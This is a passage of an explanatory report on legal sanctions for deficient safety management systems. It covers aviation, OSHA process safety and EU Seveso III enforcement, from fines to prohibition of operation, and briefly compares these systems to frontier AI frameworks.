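# Sanctions for deficient safety management systems, from fines to prohibition of operation

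## Safety management systems and what the law can do when one is deficient

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, roles, procedures and checks an organisation uses to find its hazards, control them and review whether the controls work. The law requires airlines, aircraft manufacturers and many chemical plants to run one. This duty covers how the organisation makes decisions about safety, whereas an ordinary safety rule might set the thickness of a tank wall. An inspector can therefore find a plant in breach even when nothing is leaking.

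Regulators who find such a breach can give advice, order a correction, impose a fine or, in some industries, shut the operation down. It is much less clear whether a management failing alone has ever been enough for a shutdown, or whether regulators and courts have always also required a concrete hazard, such as a corroded pipe.

The nearest counterpart of an SMS at an AI company is a frontier AI framework, which sets out the developer's procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. If a regulator found such a framework deficient, could it lawfully halt the training or deployment of a model? Should it be able to do so without evidence that the model is dangerous?

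### What an SMS contains

US aviation law has one of the clearest definitions of a safety management system (SMS). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015), usually cited as 14 CFR Part 5, divides an SMS into four components. Safety policy sets objectives and assigns accountability, up to an "accountable executive" who controls the money and staff. Safety risk management covers finding hazards, assessing risk and designing controls. Safety assurance covers monitoring, audits and investigations, and safety promotion covers training and communication.

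*Safety Management Systems* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, uses an example to show how the components connect. An air carrier's pilots notice that landings at one airport have recently become harder. Without an SMS, each pilot may keep the observation private, so nobody sees the pattern.

Suppose the carrier is a small charter airline that does have an SMS. Its pilots file reports through a confidential system that protects them from reprisal. A manager sees several reports about the same runway and starts the risk management process by examining the airport's surroundings, the aircraft, the crews and the landing procedure. Say the analysis points to new buildings that make crosswinds gusty near the ground. The gusts are a hazard, which Part 5 defines as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. The risk combines how severe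 the outcome would be with how likely it is. The airline judges the risk too high and drafts a control that lowers the crosswind limit for that runway and includes a briefing for every pilot. Before adopting the control, it must evaluate whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. It must also notify the airport, which may be able to deal with the hazard at its source.

Some months later an audit finds that the rough landings have continued. The inspector guidance in the FAA's *Safety Management System* (2026) distinguishes two explanations. If some pilots never got the briefing or ignore the limit, the airline takes corrective action, such as retraining. If the pilots follow the limit and the landings are still rough, the control is ineffective, and the airline has to go back to risk management and redesign it. The airline must keep records of these checks for at least five years, so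 a later inspector can reconstruct what the managers knew and when.

### Three laws that require one

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires sites that hold threshold quantities of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals to practise process safety management (PSM). A team must analyse the hazards of each process and revisit the analysis at least every five years. The employer must assess any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it, start investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours, and audit its own compliance at least every three years.

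The European Union's counterpart is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III. Every operator it covers must write a major-accident prevention policy. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances ("upper-tier" sites) must carry out that policy through an SMS and submit a safety report showing that the system is in effect. Sites with smaller quantities may carry out the policy by other suitable means. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, lists seven matters that a Seveso SMS must address: organisation and personnel, identifying and evaluating major hazards, operational control, management of change, emergency planning, monitoring of performance, and audit and review. The operator must also be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has taken all necessary measures, so an operator that lacks this proof has a problem even if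 no inspector has identified a particular danger.

Part 5 has applied to scheduled airlines since 2015. In 2024 the FAA extended it to charter airlines, air-tour operators and the main aircraft manufacturers, and existing charter airlines have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The agency counted 215 accidents among charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019, with 121 deaths, and judged in hindsight that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of the accidents that killed or seriously injured people. It described the good experience of companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily as "anecdotal evidence" and did not quantify the benefits. The 2024 rule therefore contains no measured effect on accident rates to support grounding an airline purely because its SMS is weak.

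### How a system can be deficient

Sometimes a required element is missing, as when a charter airline has no confidential reporting system or a refinery has never analysed the hazards of one of its units. This deficiency is the easiest to prove because the inspector only has to ask for the document.

A system can also exist on paper and not work. Aviation regulators have thought hard about how to grade this. In SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), a joint product of the FAA, its European counterpart and a number of other authorities, inspectors rate each process on four levels:

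- Present: the organisation has documented it.
- Suitable: it fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks.
- Operating: people use it and it produces an output.
- Effective: it achieves the desired outcome and improves safety.

The legal consequences attach to the lower levels. A new applicant whose processes are not all present and suitable should not get its certificate. In an established organisation, a process that is not operating warrants a formal finding. But if a process operates and achieves nothing, SM ICG advises inspectors to issue at most an "observation", in effect a suggestion. This is probably because effectiveness is more a matter of opinion than whether a document exists. In the same guidance, SM ICG acknowledges that inspectors' judgements may be subjective and warns against pass/fail scores. The FAA also limits how its assessments are used. Its inspectors rate the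 maturity of an operator's SMS to decide where to direct their attention, and the agency does not intend the rating to determine whether an operator may expand.

Then there is the organisation that knows about a fault and leaves it. PSM sites must resolve the recommendations of their hazard analyses in a timely manner and document that they have corrected the deficiencies their audits found. In Europe the authority has four months after an inspection to tell the operator what to fix, and it must return within six months if it found an important breach. Serious failure to carry out those fixes counts towards a prohibition of use under Article 19 of the directive. Known, uncorrected faults are the hardest to excuse, because the company's own files prove the knowledge. (This has an awkward side effect: a company with lazy auditors leaves much less evidence against itself.)

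### Management and physical deficiencies

All of these are management deficiencies, which are failings in how an organisation handles safety. A physical deficiency is a failing in the plant, aircraft or product, such as a leaking tank. The two often occur together. In another of the FAA's examples, a technician on an aircraft production line unknowingly uses a badly calibrated tool, and pilots later notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls. The affected aircraft have a physical deficiency, which the manufacturer addresses by sending maintenance instructions to everyone who flies them. The calibration process that failed to catch the tool is a management deficiency. If the manufacturer repaired the aircraft without correcting that process, another badly calibrated tool would cause the same fault.

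OSHA's process safety management (PSM) rule is stricter about deficient equipment than about lapses in the management system. When equipment falls outside its safe limits, the employer must correct it "before further use", unless interim measures keep the operation safe. The rule sets no such condition for an overdue hazard analysis or an open audit finding. The employer must deal with those "promptly" or "in a timely manner", and the process can run in the meantime.

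Regulators seem much more willing to let a management deficiency block a new operation than stop an existing one. A new PSM facility may not bring in its chemicals until a team has analysed the hazards and the employer has resolved the team's recommendations, even if the equipment is in perfect order. Similarly, a new charter airline needs an SMS from the outset, while existing ones got three years to build theirs. One plausible reason for the difference is that a halt hurts existing staff and customers, while a delayed start mostly disrupts plans.

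### The range of responses

The responses available to regulators run roughly as follows, from mild to severe. Few regulators have all of them.

| Response | What happens | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or warning | The inspector points out the fault and suggests a remedy | Correct |
| Correction order | The organisation must fix the fault by a set date | Correct |
| Fine | The organisation pays for the breach and usually carries on | Punish |
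| Limit on activity | Work continues under tighter conditions, such as smaller stocks or fewer routes | Prevent |
| Partial halt | One unit, aircraft type or activity stops | Prevent |
| Full halt | The whole operation stops until the regulator is satisfied | Prevent |
| Loss of permission | The regulator suspends or revokes the licence or certificate | Prevent, sometimes punish |
| Prosecution | A court tries the company or its managers | Punish |

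The purposes of these sanctions overlap in practice. The fine OSHA imposed on BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery punished a past breach, but such a fine also gives other companies a reason to correct their own faults. A halt to operations is meant to prevent harm, but it can easily cost a company more than a fine. Certificate action in aviation can serve either purpose, since the FAA can suspend a certificate until the airline fixes a problem or revoke it for what the airline has already done.

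Prosecution comes last in the table because it can end in a criminal record or prison. But it does not make the plant safer immediately, and a company can keep operating while it faces trial. If severity were measured by how much a sanction limits a company's ability to operate, prosecution would rank above the fine and below halts to operation.

### Starting mildly and escalating

Responsive regulation is the best-known account of how a regulator should choose among these responses. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book on the theory, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators should begin with persuasion, hold heavier sanctions in reserve and use them when a firm refuses to cooperate.

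Ayres and Braithwaite's argument rests on the premise that firms comply for different reasons. Some comply only when it is profitable. Most comply most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive may think either way on different days. Firms in the first group will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, but a regulator that mostly punishes will offend the second group, spend its budget on litigation and teach the industry to look for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite take their answer from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if both cooperate. In many versions of that game, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, then retaliating, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again.

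Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, forms the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, shutdown or licence suspension and, at the tip, licence revocation. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory Theory* (2017), add an administrative notice between the warning letter and the civil penalty.

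The middle steps make the threat believable. A regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. Braithwaite also suggested that the more severe the sanction at the top, the more a regulator can achieve by talking. The suggestion came from a study of 96 Australian agencies, in which a cluster with enormous powers, including oil and gas regulators able to stop production on a rig, hardly ever used them. He acknowledged that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest. *Responsive regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, cites later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence.

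A regulator moves up the pyramid mainly because a firm is uncooperative, and much less because the danger is large. A company that leaves an audit finding about its management system open through a warning, an order and a fine could therefore be shut down even if nothing has leaked. But Braithwaite also makes escalation depend on what is morally and politically acceptable, and a shutdown is far easier to defend over a cracked vessel than over missing documents alone.

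The presumption that regulators should escalate only after milder measures fail also depends on that failure being tolerable. It is tolerable for most late paperwork, but less so where the first sign that persuasion has failed might be an explosion. In those cases, a regulator needs the power to start with one of the more severe sanctions.

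## Fines and orders to correct under US workplace safety law

OSHA can fine an employer and order it to correct a violation, but to stop work at a plant it has to persuade a federal judge that people are in imminent danger. In practice, the US response to a deficient safety management system at a chemical site consists almost entirely of fines and deadlines for correction.

US regulators do fine companies for pure management deficiencies. In November 2026 Gross (2026), in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*, reported that California had fined Marathon's Martinez refinery. The company had locked out its regular workers and had not properly trained all of their replacements. (California and some other states run their own workplace safety programmes with OSHA's approval.)

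### From inspection to citation

An OSHA case starts with an inspection. The agency may be responding to a complaint or an accident, or inspecting workplaces across a dangerous industry, as it began to do with refineries in 2007. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) is the independent tribunal that hears disputes over OSHA's charges. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) reports 30,283 OSHA inspections in fiscal year 2025 and forecasts 20,855 for 2026.

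Suppose an inspector finds that a food plant with 20 employees is two years overdue on its five-yearly hazard analysis. The plant cools its warehouse with enough ammonia to fall under the PSM rule. OSHA then issues a citation, a written charge that names the rule, proposes a penalty and sets a deadline for abatement, OSHA's term for correcting the violation.

How much the plant owes depends mostly on how OSHA classifies the violation. Gilmore (2026), in *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*, a memorandum to the agency's regional administrators, gives the maximums now in force:

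| Class | What OSHA has to show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Other-than-serious | A breach unlikely to cause death or serious harm | $16,550 |
| Serious | A breach that could cause death or serious harm | $16,550 |
| Repeat | The employer has committed much the same violation before | $165,514 |
| Wilful | The employer knew of the violation and intentionally disregarded the law, or was plainly indifferent to safety | $165,514 |
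| Failure to abate | The citation is final, the correction date has passed and the fault remains | $16,550 a day, generally for at most 30 days |

The overdue hazard analysis could fall into almost any of these classes. On a first inspection, it is probably a serious violation. If the inspector finds emails showing that the manager decided to skip the analysis to save money, the violation becomes wilful and the maximum fine rises tenfold. If OSHA cited the plant for the same thing last year and the plant still has not done the analysis, the penalty can reach 30 × $16,550 = $496,500.

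OSHA sets the fine for a serious violation by combining the severity of the possible injury with its probability. Severity is high for an ammonia release because it can kill. But an old analysis does not make a release likely soon, so an inspector might well choose the lower of the two probability grades, which gives a fine of $11,823. A leaking valve on the same system would more easily justify the full $16,550. Although the scale has no specific rule for management deficiencies, it probably leads to lower fines for them than for physical ones.

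OSHA then applies reductions, which it made more generous in July 2025. Employers with 11 to 25 workers now get 70% off instead of 60%, so the food plant's penalty drops to about $3,500 instead of about $4,700. The maximum discount for a good record doubled to 20%. According to Mondaq's *OSHA enhances penalty reductions and payment plans for small businesses*, small employers can also get up to 25% off for an effective SMS, so the quality of the whole system can affect the fine for a single breach. The minimum penalty OSHA would propose for a serious violation fell from $1,221 (OSHA, 2025) to $1,085. By law, the maximum penalties rise each year with the October consumer price index, but they did not change in 2026 because the government shutdown prevented the October 2025 figure from being produced.

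Large penalties come from counting one failing as many violations. OSHA usually treats a failing as one violation, but in cases it calls "egregious" it can cite every instance separately. State regulators do the same. *Mass Casualty Explosions Bring Record Penalties* (Barab, 2026) describes how Washington State fined Nippon Dynawave, a paper mill operator, $9.2 million after a tank of caustic liquid failed in May 2026 and killed 11 workers. An inspection firm had told the company by August 2025 that the tank walls were far too thin. The state issued 43 wilful citations, one for each week that the company kept using the tank unchanged after the report. It also found that Nippon lacked proper inspection records for 28 other tanks.

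Most cases involve much smaller fines. After ammonia severely burned an employee at a Nebraska meat plant, OSHA proposed a fine of $182,926 for 16 serious violations, including deficiencies in the plant's process safety management programme (ISHN, *Worker in meat processing plant burned by anhydrous ammonia*, 2019).

### Contesting a citation

The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation, the penalty or the correction date, after which an uncontested citation becomes final. If the employer contests, the case goes to an administrative law judge, whose decision stands unless one of the Commission's three members orders a review. The losing party can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

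Few cases reach a hearing. Of the 1,753 cases the judges closed in fiscal year 2025, OSHRC counts 23 that involved a hearing, and most of the rest ended in settlements or withdrawals. When the proposed penalties reach $205,000, the case can go to a settlement judge, who usually requires each side to send someone with authority to settle.

If an employer contests a citation in good faith and "not solely for delay or avoidance of penalties", the period for correcting the violation does not begin until the Commission issues a final order, under section 10 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSHA's *Procedure for Enforcement*). The food plant could therefore dispute its citation and lawfully leave the hazard analysis undone while it waits, without incurring the daily penalty for failure to abate.

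Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) analysed hundreds of appeals and found that judges now take over two years to resolve them, up from less than 18 months in 2015. The Commission, however, reports that its judges resolved 91% of complex cases within 20 months in 2025, so the two counts probably cover different sets of cases. Both sources report delays at the upper level, where the Commission needs two members to decide anything. It had none from April to November 2025, and in April 2026 it reported having one. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the average case there had been waiting 26 months. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for June 2026* (2026) records 36 pending cases and none resolved that month.

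Dayton Tire is an extreme example. In April 1994, after a fatal accident at its Oklahoma City factory, OSHA cited the company for 107 wilful violations of the lockout rule, which requires workers to cut a machine's power and lock it off before they service it. OSHA proposed a penalty of $70,000 for each violation, or $7.49 million in total. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) took until September 2010 to uphold 99 of the violations, in *Secretary of Labor v. Dayton Tire, Bridgestone/Firestone*. An appeals court then found too little evidence that they were wilful and sent the penalty of almost $2 million back for reassessment. The Associated Press' *Appeals Court Remands Dayton Tire Safety Citations* describes the factory as Dayton's "former" plant by that time.

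Once an order is final, the government can ask an appeals court to enforce it, and ignoring it then becomes expensive. ELR's *Reich v. Sea Sprite Boat Co* (1995) describes a boat builder that OSHA first cited in 1986 for spraying flammable chemicals in a booth without sprinklers. The practice continued despite more citations and a $135,000 penalty. In 1992 the court ordered the company to spray only in a booth with sprinklers, and after the company defied the order for two years, the court imposed a $1,452,000 penalty. This is the closest the ordinary process comes to halting operations, because the court banned a way of working until the company had the right equipment. The order came six years after the first citation and concerned a physical deficiency.

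### Asking a court to stop the work

Section 13 of the Act, *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, covers urgent cases. It allows a federal district court to restrain "conditions or practices" that can reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before the ordinary process can remove the danger. The court can order the employer to fix the problem and can bar everyone from the dangerous area except those needed to fix it.

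OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* sets out what the inspector does before that. Inspectors should reach the site on the day of the report if possible, and no later than the next day. They tell the employer about the danger and ask it to move workers away. If the employer agrees and removes the hazard, OSHA does not go to court, though it still issues citations. If the employer refuses, the inspector gets permission to post a notice of imminent danger and tells the workers they have the right to refuse work in that area. Senior officials and the department's lawyers then decide whether to seek a restraining order. An order that a judge grants without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

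According to the manual, the agency itself cannot close a worksite or order workers to leave. European authorities, by contrast, can themselves prohibit a hazardous plant from operating.

The word "practices" in section 13 is broad enough to include a management deficiency, but it is hard to show that an accident is reasonably likely before the ordinary process ends. When a hazard analysis is overdue, nobody knows how likely an accident is, so a judge has little basis for an order. The likelihood is much easier to show for a tank with walls known to be too thin. The slowness of the Review Commission makes the test easier for OSHA to meet, because if a contest takes four years, a danger that would probably kill someone within three arguably counts as imminent. Under the manual, inspectors who have clear evidence that harm will come before a contested case is final should consult their superiors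 and, where appropriate, post a notice.

No court seems to have stopped a plant under section 13 over a PSM failure. The Labor Secretary did use the section against Dayton Tire in 1994, in *Reich v. Dayton Tire*, which Leonard (1994) decided. That dispute concerned the lockout of machines after a worker had died. Lockout is a procedure, so the case was closer to a management deficiency than one over a leaking tank would be, but the hazard was also obvious.

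If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers can sue to make the Secretary do so. The law firm Littler reports that a federal appeals court has ruled that they can do this only while OSHA's own enforcement proceedings are under way.

Even a successful petition might not shut a refinery completely. Section 13 lets staff stay on site if they are needed to keep a "continuous process operation" able to resume without a full stop, or to carry out a shutdown safely. A refinery is such an operation, and stopping one abruptly is risky.

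### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. In September BP settled with OSHA for $21 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. OSHA's account of the case shows that the settlement mostly concerned how the refinery was managed. An independent auditor would evaluate the refinery's process safety management (PSM) programme, and BP had to carry out every feasible recommendation. BP also had to check whether each piece of equipment had adequate pressure relief (valves or similar devices that open before the equipment bursts). It had until 22 September 2009 to meet these requirements.

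Four more workers died in separate incidents before that deadline. At least one of the deaths resulted from a process safety failure. In January 2008, the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee. OSHA issued four serious citations, for which it could have fined BP up to $28,000 at the then maximum of $7,000 each.

OSHA inspected the refinery from May to October 2009 and proposed $87.43 million in new penalties. The US Department of Labor explained the arithmetic when it announced them. Each of 270 notices of failure to abate cost $7,000 × 30 days = $210,000, which made $56.7 million. Each of 439 new wilful violations cost the maximum of $70,000, which made $30.73 million. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* breaks the 709 items down by subject:

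| What OSHA alleged | Items | Penalty each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient pressure-relief devices | 411 | $70,000 | $28.77m |
| Operating procedures without safe limits | 28 | $70,000 | $1.96m |
| Studies of relief devices not done | 28 | $210,000 | $5.88m |
| Industry standard for automatic safety systems not implemented | 242 | $210,000 | $50.82m |

Two thirds of the proposed fine, $58.66 million, was for missing limits, missing studies and a standard that BP had not put into practice. These are largely management deficiencies, although the standard also governs hardware design. So OSHA is willing to propose a record fine for work a company has not done, without showing that a particular valve or pipe is about to fail. In this case, however, the site had a terrible history and BP had promised in writing to do the work.

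Because BP settled in 2005 rather than contest the citations, they were final and the correction period was running. If BP had contested them in good faith for four years, OSHA could not have imposed the largest part of the 2009 penalty. An employer that cooperates early can therefore face daily penalties it would have avoided by litigating, contrary to the principles of responsive regulation.

BP paid $50.6 million for the failure-to-abate notices in 2010. The US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* calls this the full penalty. The original figure was $6.09 million higher because of a clerical error. The department's lawyers had found that 29 of the notices, at $210,000 each, were duplicates.

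The wilful citations shrank much more. US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* covers 409 of the 439, for which BP paid $13,027,000 in 2012. The published total works out to the dollar if each surviving citation cost the maximum for its class at the time:

| Outcome | Original citations | After grouping | Penalty each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as wilful | 57 | 57 | $70,000 | $3,990,000 |
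| Accepted as serious | 31 | 31 | $7,000 | $217,000 |
| Changed to repeat | 61 | 34 | $70,000 | $2,380,000 |
| Changed to unclassified | 150 | 92 | $70,000 | $6,440,000 |
| Withdrawn | 110 | 0 | – | $0 |
| Total | 409 | 214 | | $13,027,000 |

OSHA seems to have given no discount on any single citation. At $70,000 each, the 409 citations would have cost $28.63 million. Withdrawals reduced that by $7.7 million, merging citations by $5.95 million, and the lower fines for serious citations by $1.95 million. An "unclassified" citation carries no label such as wilful, which probably suited BP because a finding of wilfulness can hurt a company in later cases.

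OSHA withdrew the 110 citations, a quarter of the original total, because BP produced documents after the inspection showing that the equipment met accepted engineering practice, was out of service or fell outside the PSM rule. The withdrawals show the risk of inferring from missing documents that equipment is dangerous. Such a mistake would have mattered much more if the sanction had been a shutdown, because no one can restore four months of lost production. BP continued to contest the other 30 citations, which concerned how much pressure may drop on the way into a relief valve.

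OSHA never ordered the refinery to stop, and its timelines of the case list no petition under section 13. BP could keep operating while the violations remained open. In 2010, it had to accept closer supervision through outside experts, regular meetings and quarterly reports to OSHA, and a line of communication to its boards in North America and London. It also had to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery. In July 2012, more than seven years after the explosion, OSHA confirmed that BP had corrected all the failure-to-abate violations. The 2010 agreement probably did more for the workers than the fine, but BP signed it while facing the fine, so their effects are hard to separate.

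### Whether delay pays

The usual economic model of deterrence treats the fine as a price. A company that cares only about money will put off a correction if

*G > p × F*

where *G* is what it gains by waiting, *p* is the chance that the regulator catches it and makes the penalty stick, and *F* is the fine. The formula applies equally to other capped fines, including those that AI developers face.

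In the food plant example, suppose a new hazard analysis and the repairs it will recommend cost $200,000. If the company can earn 8% on that money elsewhere, waiting a year is worth $16,000. We assume that an inspection has a 5% chance of finding the problem each year and that no reductions for small employers apply.

| Situation | Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected penalty | Gain from waiting a year |
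|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation yet, violation is serious | 5% | $16,550 | $828 | $16,000 |
| No citation yet, violation is wilful | 5% | $165,514 | $8,276 | $16,000 |
| Final order, correction date has passed | 50% | $496,500 | $248,250 | $16,000 |

Before a citation, delaying compliance is cheaper than complying, even for an owner who knows the delay is illegal. For a serious violation, the chance of a fine would have to reach 97% before complying became cheaper. After a final order, delay becomes the more expensive choice because OSHA knows where to look and charges by the day. The fines therefore give a company little reason to build a good SMS on its own initiative, but a strong reason to fix faults that an inspector has already found, at least if the company is small and cannot afford to litigate.

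Even the penalties in the last row may not deter a large company. If BP could have spent the $500 million in 2005 but delayed it for four years, it gained about $160 million at 8% a year. The two later settlements came to $63.6 million, so delay would have been profitable even if BP had been certain of getting caught. The comparison is rough because BP committed the $500 million in 2010 and had made many safety improvements before then. The maximum penalties have since more than doubled. At 2026 rates, the same notices and citations, settled the same way, would cost about $150 million, still slightly less than the gain.

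The formula leaves out the accident, which can easily cost more than any fine. If a delay adds a 1% annual chance of a $2 billion disaster, its expected cost to the company is $20 million a year, whatever OSHA does. But that deters only managers who believe the 1% estimate. At Nippon Dynawave, as Barab tells it, local managers asked for a new tank in the 2026 budget. The parent company replied that the local managers would have to cut other capital spending first, and they chose other projects. An inspection report in their files rated the likelihood and consequence of failure as high. One function of an SMS is to require someone with authority over the money to respond to a report like that.

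### Evidence on deterrence

The best evidence on whether enforcement works comes from randomly assigned inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's regulator inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates at the inspected ones fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or went out of business more often.

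Random selection makes the comparison convincing, because regulators normally inspect places that have just had an accident, and injuries there would tend to fall anyway. The study measured the effect of the whole visit, so it does not show that the fines themselves reduced injuries. Inspectors also point out hazards that owners had not noticed.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a very similar result for federal OSHA in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each randomly assigned inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. A regulator can therefore raise *p* in the formula where it matters without paying for more inspectors.

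Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied how publicising penalties affects compliance at other workplaces. From 2009 OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000 to $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar violations and penalties, so any difference in what followed should be due to the press release. After a press release, later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres found 73% fewer violations than where there had been no press release. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

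This fits badly with the simple formula, because a press release about a neighbour does not change the fine or, as far as anyone knows, the chance of inspection. Managers may be reacting to a risk they had forgotten, or they may worry more about their reputation with workers and customers than about the penalty. In either case, a small fine can deter more than would be expected from its size, as long as people hear about it.

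All of these results are about ordinary injuries such as falls, cuts and crushed hands. They provide very little evidence about explosions, partly because disasters are rare. Suppose one workplace in a thousand has a disaster each year. Over five years, 409 workplaces would have about two, and a 9.4% reduction would bring that down to 1.9. A study would need hundreds of thousands of workplaces to detect a reduction of that size.

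The causes also differ in how long they take to find and fix. An inspector can see a missing guard on a saw in a few minutes, and the owner can fix it the same week. Finding the 709 items at Texas City took six months, and some of the corrections took years. A low injury rate can be misleading. After the explosion, a panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker investigated BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP had relied on injury rates to measure process safety, which had hindered its perception of the risk. A regulator that based its fines on injury rates could make the same mistake.

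## Prohibiting the operation of hazardous plants in Europe

In most of Europe, a safety authority can itself order a hazardous plant to stop operating, whereas OSHA has to ask a judge. EU law obliges the authority to do so if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. The law does not require an accident, a leak or an imminent danger, so a management deficiency could legally be enough. In practice, authorities stop very few plants, and the officials who have explained how they decide mostly want a physical deficiency as well.

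### What Article 19 requires

Under Article 19 of Seveso III, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), member states "shall prohibit" the use of a plant where the operator's measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are "seriously deficient".

The word "shall" makes prohibition a duty, so an authority that finds a serious deficiency and only imposes a fine has not complied with the directive. The prohibition can cover a whole site or any part of it, such as a single storage tank. It can also stop a new plant from starting up.

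The directive does not define "seriously deficient". The operator's measures presumably include its safety management system (SMS), since upper-tier sites must carry out their accident prevention policy through one. But each authority has to decide how bad an SMS must be to justify prohibition, and whether a bad SMS is enough when the tanks and valves are sound.

When deciding whether to prohibit a plant's operation, authorities must take into account any serious failure to carry out the necessary actions identified in an inspection report. For example, inspectors might find that nobody at a petrol depot tests the alarms that warn when a tank is nearly full, and give the depot three months in their report to start testing. If the depot does nothing, the case for a prohibition gets stronger, even if every alarm would have worked. But the authority still has to conclude that the depot's measures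 are seriously deficient.

Article 19 treats missing documents separately. Member states may, but do not have to, prohibit a plant from operating if its operator has not submitted a notification, a report or other required information on time. A management deficiency is clearly enough here, because the authority does not have to show that anything is wrong with the plant. This power does not cover the quality of the documents, however. If the depot submits a very poor safety report on time, the authority has to argue that the underlying measures are seriously deficient.

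Finally, operators must be able to appeal a prohibition order to a body designated under national law. Article 19 leaves open whether the plant stays shut during the appeal. An order that is suspended on appeal is of little use against an urgent danger, but if the order stays in force, a safe plant can lose months of production before anyone corrects the mistake.

### How often authorities use the power

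The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) contains the latest figures. From 2019 to 2022, nine of the 27 member states prohibited operation at a total of 67 establishments, 0.6% of the 11,059 that the directive covers. The figures for 2023 to 2026 are due in 2027.

Those 67 establishments amount to about 17 a year. Authorities inspected around 65% of upper-tier sites every year and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years, which implies at least 4,900 inspections a year. At most about one inspection in 290 therefore led to a prohibition, though this is a rough estimate, partly because some countries reported overlapping data. Prohibitions were about as rare as major accidents, of which the EU's accident database recorded 62 over the same four years. The Commission gives no reasons for the 67 prohibitions, so its figures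 don't show how many concerned safety management.

For *Survey on Enforcement*, Domján (2021) surveyed the authorities to find out whether any country had a checklist for applying Article 19 that would hold up on appeal. Iván Domján works at Hungary's disaster management directorate, which has lost an Article 19 case on appeal. Twenty authorities from 19 countries replied, including Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the directive.

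Ten respondents said that the Seveso inspectorate starts a prohibition, two named another Seveso authority, and five said that either can. Seventeen of the 20 said that the authority can prohibit operation by its own decision. In some countries, this is alongside action against the plant's permit or prosecution. Only one respondent relied solely on suspending or revoking the permit.

Domján's counts of actual orders are harder to use. The summary gives 38 orders for the previous five years but 35 plus "many" for the previous decade, although the decade includes those five years. There are at least three possible explanations:

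- The "many" came from Germany. If Germany gave a number for the five years and none for the decade, the 38 includes German orders and the 35 leaves them out.
- One of the charts is headed only "Seveso II", the name of the previous directive. The 35 may therefore cover only the older orders.
- The same table gives an "efficiency" of 92% without defining it, and 35 happens to be 92% of 38. The 35 may be the number of orders that worked.

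The survey therefore supports only a rough estimate that these authorities issued a few dozen orders in five years. This is at least compatible with the Commission's count, which covers more countries.

Outside Germany, thirteen orders followed an accident, which is over a third if the total was 35 or 38. Germany reported "many" such orders, and an official there wrote that the authorities mostly propose a prohibition after an incident. Many of the orders stopped only part of a plant's operations. Lithuania's covered particular pieces of equipment, and Germany's often cover a critical installation or a single process.

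The counts also exclude plants that stop before an order takes effect. Dutch authorities announce a prohibition to the company first, and three companies then stopped the relevant parts of their plants themselves, so the authorities did not need to impose the orders. In Finland, companies often decide after an accident not to restart until they know the process is safe. The power to prohibit probably stops more plants than the official counts include, as Braithwaite would expect of a severe sanction that regulators hold in reserve.

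### Criteria in Romania and Norway

Fifteen respondents had no fixed criteria for "seriously deficient" and decided case by case. Only Romania had put criteria into legislation, in an order of July 2021, and only Norway had put them into guidance.

The Romanian criteria fall into organisational, technical and location groups, and the presentation *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* lists them in full. The table summarises them, and its right-hand column sorts them by whether they concern management or physical deficiencies, a distinction the Romanian order does not use.

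| Group | Ground for prohibition | Kind of deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Notification, prevention policy, safety report or emergency plan not submitted on time | Management |
| Organisational | These documents lack the required structure or minimum content | Management |
| Organisational | No risk analysis that follows the official methods | Management |
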